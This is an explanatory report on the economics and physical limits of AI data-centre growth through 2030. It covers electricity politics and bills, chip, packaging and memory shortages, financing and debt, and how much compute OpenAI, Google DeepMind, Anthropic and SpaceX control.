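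The morning after the vote, senior leaders at OpenAI discussed whether to reset expectations for the company's data-centre capacity in 2027, according to one person familiar with the conversation (*The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*, Wall Street Journal, carried by Hindustan Times). OpenAI has announced no cut. Two days after the discussion, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would go ahead with its expansion (*OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*, The Indian Express). Another executive, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that some projects could be late.

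Politics seems unlikely to have a large effect on the capacity that opens in 2027, because data centres due that year are mostly well past approval. Rystad finds that about half of the US capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof. Only 16% of the planned capacity it expects companies to complete still needs approval. Slow construction delays nearly a third of the capacity it expects for those two years, far more than the pauses do. Political risk is greater for sites planned for 2029 and 2030, many of which don't have permits yet.

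### Household bills and who pays

Voters' main complaint is the price of electricity, and the evidence on whether data centres raise it is mixed. The IEA finds that rising demand doesn't necessarily raise prices if governments choose the right policies and utilities invest enough. More demand can lower bills, because it spreads the fixed cost of the grid over more units of electricity. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which states with faster demand growth tended to have lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

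The period since then looks worse, at least in the PJM region. The region's market monitor, cited by Crosier and colleagues, estimated that data centres that had not yet opened accounted for 40% of the cost of PJM's December 2025 capacity auction. Utilities pass capacity costs on to households. New Jersey's utility board said PJM's capacity prices were the main cause of bill increases of $23 to $28 a month in June 2025. The monitor also attributed to data centres up to a quarter of the 76% rise in regional wholesale prices in early 2026. Some observers blame flawed forecasts by PJM, pointing to Texas, which has many data centres but relies less on forecasts in its pricing and had a much smaller increase.

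Utilities increasingly make data centres carry more of the risk. From January 2027, Virginia will require large customers to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, about 3% of the cost of an AI data centre. The state's regulators have also ordered the utility Dominion Energy to charge data centres directly for the transmission costs they cause. Like Ohio Power's tariff, these terms should mainly deter speculators. Rystad expects such rules to have a more lasting effect than the pauses.

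PJM and federal regulators disagree over who should pay for the 6.8 GW of supply that PJM is short. PJM wants to buy new supply at an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, and its original plan would have spread the cost across all customers in each area. FERC suspended the plan in September 2026 because this might be unfair, and the US Department of Energy argued that large users should pay for the generation they need. At the maximum price, a kilowatt of new supply costs about $200 a year, or 2% of what a kilowatt of AI data centre costs, so AI companies could easily pay for it if the rules required them to.

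Several companies have promised to pay voluntarily. OpenAI says it will cover all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need and protect other customers if it cancels a project (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Google has made a similar promise for a $17 billion site in Wyoming, and Anthropic made one in February. OpenAI's latest commitments apply to future campuses that it will own and operate, but partners such as Oracle own much of the infrastructure it uses now. A company that pays its own bill in full can also still raise the market price for everyone else, as happened in PJM's auctions, unless new supply is added or demand falls at peak times.

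### China's advantage in power

China has far less trouble adding electricity. According to OpenAI's letter to the White House, China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, more than eight times as much as the US. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar alone in 2025, while the US added 53 GW of generation and storage.

These figures are for rated capacity, which exaggerates the difference because wind and solar farms produce much less on average. Even if China's 2025 additions run at only 15–20% of their rating, they would supply 65 to 87 GW. That is well over half of the 108 GW that the IEA expects the world's data centres to draw on average in 2030. Most of the electricity will go to factories, homes and vehicles, but data centres don't have to compete for it as they do in the US. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology,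 toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025).

China is also the largest producer of transformers and other grid equipment, which American utilities need in order to connect new data centres. Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips rather than grid equipment.

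## Can enough chips be made, and can they be paid for?

Chipmakers can probably supply enough chips for about 100 GW of AI data centres by the end of 2030, the low end of the likely range. Buyers can pay for that by spending a little more each year than they did in 2026. Reaching the high end, 140 GW, would take steady growth in both chip output and spending, with much of the money borrowed.

In 2026 chips replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new computing capacity, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the US think tank CNAS. The main constraint differed between companies. Microsoft still named energy in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that theirs had shifted from power to chips. The two limits also interact, because a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason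 to expand.

### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip has two main ingredients, logic and memory, and different companies make them:

1. A designer such as Nvidia or Google sends its design to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into dozens of logic dies, which do the arithmetic.
2. SK hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that can deliver data very quickly.
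3. TSMC mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on a shared base. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version of it, CoWoS, goes into nearly every major AI chip.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. The factories take years to build, so output in any year depends mostly on what a few companies decided to invest several years earlier.

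In 2025 the shortage was in packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. If AI companies needed more wafers, they could outbid smartphone makers for them.

### Logic wafers

Outbidding other industries has become harder, because the newest AI chips all need the same production lines. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced. That process accounted for only about 40% of the world's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers at the end of 2025. Its lines ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have run near or above 100% since late 2025, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance.

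Epoch AI's estimates imply that world output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers grew about 30% in the year to the end of 2025. If output keeps growing at that rate while AI's use of these wafers doubles every year, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 44% in 2028 and pass 100% in 2030. This rough projection suggests that AI companies could sustain that growth for a few years by taking wafers from other buyers, but not to the end of the decade unless TSMC expands faster.

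A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC has nearly 20 fab projects under way, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Two new 3-nanometre fabs in Tainan should start mass production, one in the first half of 2027 and the other in the first half of 2028. A second fab in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, according to an October report by the Taiwanese news site NOWnews.

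TSMC's capital spending for 2026 is $60 to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). UDN's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年* reports that JPMorgan expects spending to reach $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028. The bank forecasts that TSMC will add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its usual yearly expansion. Together, these additions would equal about 90% of TSMC's output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers at the end of 2025, which was about 325,000 a month. JPMorgan still expects demand to exceed supply.

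Wafers are therefore likely to stay scarce until at least 2028. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. By June he was calling that year's growth in demand "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Customers have already booked all of TSMC's capacity for its newest process, 2-nanometre, through 2028, and all the capacity of a fourth Arizona fab that TSMC has not started building.

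TSMC could have built more capacity, but it had reason to be careful. After the pandemic, chip buyers placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers expanded to meet extra demand that then vanished. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. To avoid overexpanding again, TSMC now sends staff to the US to check cloud companies' progress on data centres and power supply.

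### Packaging

Packaging capacity has grown much faster than wafer capacity. TSMC could package about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and the middle of analysts' estimates for the end of 2026 is about 100,000. In the spring of 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis called packaging "tight but easing".

CoWoS capacity is still a limit, however. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough of it. In October Wei said that demand was still ahead of supply despite large expansions every year. Capacity growth is also slowing, from 2.6-fold in 2024 to about 1.4-fold in 2026. The computing power of new chips can keep growing faster than that only if each packaged wafer provides more computing power.

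### Memory

Judging by prices, memory is the scarcest part in late 2026. DRAM is the working memory in computers and is also used to make HBM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was up 369% on a year earlier, to nearly $200 billion, while the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4%. These figures imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold. A standard 16-gigabit chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026.

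HBM uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so every gigabyte of it displaces several gigabytes of memory for phones and computers. Each generation of AI chip also carries more HBM than the last. Ordinary DRAM has also become scarce because AI agents spend much of their time browsing and running programs, and this work runs on conventional servers that use ordinary DRAM. HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter because sales of ordinary DRAM grew faster.

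As with wafers, AI can gain only a limited amount of memory from other buyers. It already accounts for most DRAM demand, so its supply would less than double even if it took everything that phones, PCs and cars now use. Phone and PC shipments have already fallen by about 20% in a year. Once no more can be diverted from other buyers, AI's memory supply can grow only as fast as the industry's output. SK hynix expects the DRAM demand that manufacturers can meet to grow by around 25% in 2027, according to 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

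Chip designers are finding ways to use less high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia has reportedly moved some HBM stacks from 12 layers to 8. SK hynix described such changes as a way to build more AI chips from a limited supply, and said that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can deliver.

Buyers have responded to the shortage by signing long contracts. SK hynix has agreements of up to five years with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its output for 2027 and 2028. Counting orders still under discussion, it is effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Micron has signed 26 take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for what they ordered even if they don't use it. It expects these contracts to cover over 35% of its revenue through 2030.

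The length of the shortage is less certain than manufacturers suggest. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, but the company, which had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter, benefits if customers believe this forecast. The memory industry has always gone through booms and busts, which reduced more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects this boom to end as earlier ones did, when new supply arrives in late 2027 or 2028. Micron's first new fab in Idaho should produce wafers from mid-2027.

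The research firm TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly in 2027, by 5–10% in the first quarter and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly forecasts compound to a rise of 8–31% over the year. Prices would still be far above their 2025 level, so memory would remain a large part of the cost of AI.

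Memory may come to take too large a share of the big cloud companies' capital spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) forecast that memory and storage chips would take 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total spending would rise 50%. The money left for everything else (processors, buildings, power equipment) would then fall by about 9% in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with the companies' construction plans, so either the 68% is too high or total spending will have to rise by more than 50%.

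### How much compute the industry produces

Despite these shortages, chip output is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market just after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

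Google's chips show how uneven the growth can be. Broadcom, which helps design the chips and delivers them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The newer chips are also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled from one quarter to the next, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Part of the growth comes from better chips and part from higher spending. The 49% yearly gain in computing power per dollar has been uneven. Epoch AI finds almost no gain until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Dividing the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power by the 1.49-fold gain per dollar implies that chip spending has grown about 68% a year. The hyperscalers' capital spending has grown at almost exactly the same rate, so the two sets of data support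 each other.

Chip output is already close to what is needed to reach 100 GW of AI capacity. Capacity apparently grew by about 14 GW over the past year, and four more years at that rate would bring it to 100 GW. Manufacturers would have to produce somewhat more than 14 GW of chips a year, because some would replace worn-out ones. Reaching 140 GW in the same period would take an average of 24 GW of growth a year, which is plausible given the planned fabs if memory production keeps up.

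### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Capacity to run AI agents grew faster than 8-bit compute (4.6-fold a year against 2.6-fold), mainly because of memory. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A parameter stored in one byte needs only two operations per token, so a chip serving a single user would spend nearly all its time waiting for data.

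Companies get round this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. An H100 would need about 300 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units busy. Agents make this difficult because each one keeps a long record of documents and earlier steps, which takes up memory and has to be read for every token. The chip runs out of memory or memory bandwidth long before it reaches 300 requests.

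Newer chips have improved more in memory and in the links between chips than in 8-bit arithmetic. CNAS reports that the combined speed of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has grown more than fourfold a year, close to the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity. The better memory also makes AI more dependent on HBM, the part that is hardest to get.

### The bill for 100 gigawatts

At the IEA's figure of $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt, 100 GW of AI data centres would cost $4 to $5 trillion to build from nothing. Some sites are cheaper. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Companies have also paid for the 44 GW or so that already exists, so the remaining bill is smaller:

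| | To reach 100 GW | To reach 140 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity still to build | 56 GW | 96 GW |
| Cost at $32 billion per GW | $1.8 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Cost at $40–50 billion per GW | $2.2–2.8 trillion | $3.8–4.8 trillion |
| The same per year, 2027 to 2030 | $560–700 billion | $960 billion–1.2 trillion |

Replacing old chips adds to this. Chips installed by the end of 2025 will be at least five years old by the end of 2030. In Epoch AI's 10 GW example, chips and their racks made up a little over 60% of the total cost. At that share, refitting 30 GW with new chips and racks would cost about $800 billion, or $200 billion a year over four years.

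Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, according to figures Fortune gathered in October. So 100 GW needs yearly spending at or somewhat above the 2026 level, while 140 GW needs at least 1.5 times that level. Some of the 2026 money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but these four are not the only companies building data centres.

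### Spending more than they earn

Spending plans have grown faster than investors expected. In January 2026 Wall Street analysts forecast about $485 billion of AI capital spending for the year, and by July they forecast $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). The five largest hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, and their operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in before investment) about 23%. Based on those trends, Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, but it did so in the second, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

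Oracle was the first to cross that line, and Amazon was close by the spring. Amazon's operating cash flow over the previous year had risen 30% to $148.5 billion, but only $1.2 billion was left after capital spending, compared with about $26 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI's trends implied that Alphabet and Meta would follow in 2027, but The Next Web reported in October that spending had already pushed both into negative free cash flow. Microsoft is projected to cross last, in 2028.

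All five are still very profitable. A company pays for a data centre at once but deducts the cost from its profits over several years, so profits can look healthy while cash runs down. If spending grows beyond what the business earns, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell new shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia have sold bonds, according to The Decoder. The companies also use large leases, according to FactSet (2026). These spread the cost over time but commit the companies to future payments.

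In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was making the global financial system riskier. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If AI profits disappoint, the chipmaker loses sales and its investment loses value at the same time, and lenders may turn out to have spread their risk less than they thought.

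### How Anthropic finances its compute

Anthropic doesn't have a hyperscaler's profits from other businesses, so it gets capacity by promising to pay for it over many years. A confidential prospectus listed at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners over a decade, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026):

| Partner | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic withdraw? |
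|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | | Only after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No, it pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Mostly, at 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
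| AMD | Over $20 billion | | |

Anthropic's firm obligations to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. It told investors that it needs them because the supply of compute will be the main limit on its growth. By the time it filed publicly for its stock-market listing in October, its commitments had reached $895.4 billion through 2045.

Spread evenly over 19 years, the commitments come to about $47 billion a year. Anthropic was already spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The commitments are therefore less extreme than they look from the total, provided that revenue does not fall. But the payments are probably larger in the first decade, and Anthropic will owe most of the money even if customers leave or a cheaper kind of chip appears.

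Suppliers and investors carry part of the risk. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 GW of computing equipment for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion, for a 1 GW Anthropic project, closed in June. At that price, 20 GW would cost $700 billion. As well as supplying Anthropic with chips, AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of its shares. The Bank of England is worried about this kind of circular financing.

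A supplier can also guarantee an AI company's lease or loan, promising to pay if the AI company can't. This lets a young company borrow on an established one's credit. But if the AI company failed, the supplier would lose a customer and owe the guaranteed sum.

### OpenAI's smaller target

OpenAI, by contrast, has lowered its public figures. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was defending commitments of $1.4 trillion. By February 2026 the company was telling investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to Futurism (2026), citing CNBC. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion.

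Despite the cut, OpenAI's compute spending was still growing threefold a year in November 2026, and $600 billion over five years averages $120 billion a year, far more than the company earned in 2025. But the cut shows that headline totals can shrink by more than half within months. Take-or-pay contracts are better evidence of what companies will build, because they can't shrink that way.

### Is the industry building too much?

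Sceptics point to the gap between what the industry spends and what it earns. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia calculated that AI would need $600 billion of yearly revenue to justify its infrastructure. In the April 2026 blog post *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach puts actual revenue at roughly $50 to $100 billion. Dubach also argues that the cost of running models is falling so fast that today's chips could lose their value before their owners have paid them off.

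So far old chips have kept their value well. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and CNAS found that renting one cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. Epoch AI found that developers were still training frontier models on leading chips a median of 3.9 years after the chips' release. Cheaper AI has led people to use more of it, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

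Revenue is also rising quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026, even though the company had to limit customers' use at peak hours. Those limits make it hard to argue that the industry has too many chips.

However, a shortage is weaker evidence about 2029. Buyers who fear running out order more than they need, as they did during the pandemic, and they may be doing so again now, hidden by long contracts. The fabs and data centres that companies began in 2026 will open in 2027 and 2028, when memory prices may also fall. An overbuild is therefore unlikely before 2028 but quite possible afterwards. Slow chip production lowers the risk because it stops companies from building as much as they would like while demand is most uncertain.

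### How fast revenue has to grow

The plans depend on AI revenue roughly doubling every year. At $9 billion a year per gigawatt over five years, plus about $0.4 billion a year per gigawatt for electricity, running 100 GW would cost about $940 billion a year before salaries or any profit. To cover that in 2030, revenue would have to grow 75% a year from $100 billion in 2026, or 108% a year from $50 billion. For 140 GW, the growth rates would be 90% and 126%.

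AI doesn't have to earn all of that directly. Google and Meta use some of their chips to improve search and advertising, and the extra income doesn't count as AI revenue. Buildings also last much longer than five years. But the calculation leaves out the cost of capital, which grows as companies borrow more. If AI revenue started at $100 billion and grew 50% a year, which would be exceptional in almost any other industry, it would reach about $506 billion in 2030. That would pay for 54 GW, only about 10 GW more than the world had in late 2026.

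## Which companies have the compute, and how do they compete for it?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, probably had the most compute of any AI developers at the end of 2025, with Anthropic third. The five largest developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, mostly by renting capacity years in advance. Anthropic also rents data centres from a direct rival, SpaceX.

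### Owning compute and using it

A company can own far more compute than its AI developers use. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of all those sold, but it rents many of them to other companies and uses others for products such as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much compute each developer can use, whoever owns it:

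| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

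The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips that can run, assuming that OpenAI rents the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling each year. At market prices, OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion would pay for nearly the same number, 1.64 million chips.

The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. Roughly half of that probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. Epoch AI's average for the whole fleet is 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which gives a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even lower figure. Cheaper chips,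 or capacity that arrived late in the year, could explain the difference.

The estimates for Google and Meta start from the chips each company bought. Epoch AI subtracts those not yet running, then estimates the AI laboratory's share of the rest. For DeepMind the calculation is 5 million × 69% × 46%. DeepMind's 46% share is mostly guesswork, though it draws on a statement from Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Because that share is uncertain, DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI. SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were in two well-studied sites, Colossus 1 and 2.

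### Who uses the rest?

The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months, which puts the five developers' share at 38%. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running. Fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running too in that case, so the share rises only to about 47%.

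Other parts of Google and Meta probably used up to 2.7 million, though that includes chips Google rented to Anthropic. Much of this compute runs recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each user sees. There is no good breakdown of the remaining roughly 7 million. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and developers of AI for video, biology and robotics.

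### How long can the leaders outgrow the industry?

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's compute only while there is compute for them to take from other users. Epoch AI calls this headroom. The two had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

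- After 2.5 years it is 20% × (4/3)^2.5, or 41%.
- After five years it is 20% × (4/3)^5, or 84%.

The world's stock has recently grown more slowly than that, 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the two companies would pass 80% in a little over three years. They would probably find it harder to gain share well before then, because Google and Meta need chips for their own businesses and long contracts tie up much of the rest.

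Once two companies use nearly all the compute, their combined total can grow only as fast as the world's. For their total to keep quadrupling every year, chipmakers' annual sales of computing power would have to quadruple every year too. Computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Two years of such growth would bring it to about 7% of world output, and three years to nearly 20%. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

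The arithmetic is sound, but the growth rates come from only two years of data, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as stable trends. Weaker revenue, for example, could also slow the leaders' growth before they run out of headroom.

### Targets for 2027 and 2030

OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. In April 2026 it announced plans for 30 GW by 2030, as UDN's *目標相當宏大 OpenAI擬在2030年算力增至30GW* (2026) reports. Reaching 30 GW at the end of that year would mean its power had grown 74% a year from 1.9 GW. With chips improving by 40% a year, its compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of fourfold. Growth would be fastest early on, since OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If it had 12 GW at the end of 2027, its power would need to grow only 36% a year to reach 30 GW.

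OpenAI's figures probably refer to IT power, so 30 GW would need 36 to 42 GW of facility power. That is 26% to 42% of the 100 to 140 GW the world will probably have.

Much of this capacity exists only in contracts. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had met its goal of 10 GW in the US years early, but it had signed contracts for 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Around the same time, it paused a project in Britain and dropped one in Norway. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports that later, in July, OpenAI raised its projected compute spending up to 2030 by a quarter.

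Anthropic has no comparable public target for 2030. The nearest figure, 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, comes from another OpenAI memo, described by Tangermann in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. OpenAI wrote that memo before Anthropic signed its contracts with SpaceX, and did so to show that OpenAI was ahead. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus gives the value of its contracts but not their capacity in gigawatts.

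SpaceX has the most ambitious target. It had 1.7 GW at the end of September 2026, and Elon Musk said in October that he would be surprised if it brought less than 13 GW online by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. SpaceX would have to add almost as much in 15 months as the whole world did in the past year. Colossus 2 took about 16 months to reach its first gigawatt, so SpaceX is very unlikely to meet the target.

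### Contracts, shareholdings and custom chips

Companies secure most new capacity through long-term contracts, often before it is built. OpenAI has contracts with Oracle for 6 GW, most of it still in development, and an eight-year agreement with Amazon that includes 2 GW of Trainium chips, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. But a person familiar with OpenAI's figures said in September that the company was still very short of compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply could meet only about 70% of demand.

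Money alone doesn't get a company enough compute quickly. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Yet according to its prospectus, it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The company buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand is higher than expected, it rents more at short notice, at a higher price per unit. These short-notice purchases came to $5.0 billion for a single quarter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*).

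Some suppliers also own shares in their customers, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. The AI company gets money and a supplier with a stake in its success, while the supplier gets a large customer for its chips.

Companies can also use custom chips instead of waiting for Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that an hour on Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less to provide than an hour on Nvidia's similarly fast GB200. OpenAI is developing its own chips with Broadcom, which plans to deploy 1.3 GW of them in its 2027 financial year. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The software makes it easier to use whatever capacity is available and to change suppliers.

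AI companies also ration their own products. OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora in early 2026 to free compute for its main services, and in April users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code reached their usage limits sooner than they expected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026).

### Renting from a rival

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for its own models. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. By October the two companies had extended the deal several times, and Anthropic may now pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Anthropic pays about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which it expected in December.

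SpaceX had a strong reason to rent compute to a competitor. Its AI business lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. By the third quarter, Anthropic reportedly accounted for over a third of SpaceX's revenue. Google also rents compute from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month.

Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or $5.30 per chip per hour. Epoch AI suspected at the time that this was well above the market price. Rents for new chips then rose so much that the deal looks less expensive in hindsight.

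Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice once fixed periods expire in January and March 2027. Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). SpaceX can therefore take back the chips if it needs them for its own models, and Anthropic can leave if it finds cheaper compute.

Anthropic has more to lose from a sudden cancellation. A full year of SpaceX's compute at $3.1 billion a month costs $37 billion. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's payments under its longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. SpaceX could therefore account for a little under half of Anthropic's spending on compute, though a smaller share of the compute if it charges more than other suppliers. Much of the capacity that might replace it won't arrive until later.

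Reports in November conflicted on whether the arrangement will last. Musk said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW, but Anthropic has announced no such order. Sen writes in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that, according to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Neither company has confirmed this. Both accounts may be true, since Anthropic could give up older chips while renting more new ones.

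### What an hour on a chip costs

Companies without long contracts rent chips by the hour, so hourly prices are a useful sign of scarcity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how demand for H100s and H200s held steady or grew, partly because companies were running more open-weight models. Until late 2025 the industry had expected rents for these older chips to fall as the faster Blackwell chips arrived.

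| Nvidia chip | Change in rent during 2026 | Recent price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | +35% | $2.74 (October) |
| H200 | +160% | $6.53 (November) |
| B200 | +120% | $9.52 (November) |
| B300 | | $10.85 (November) |

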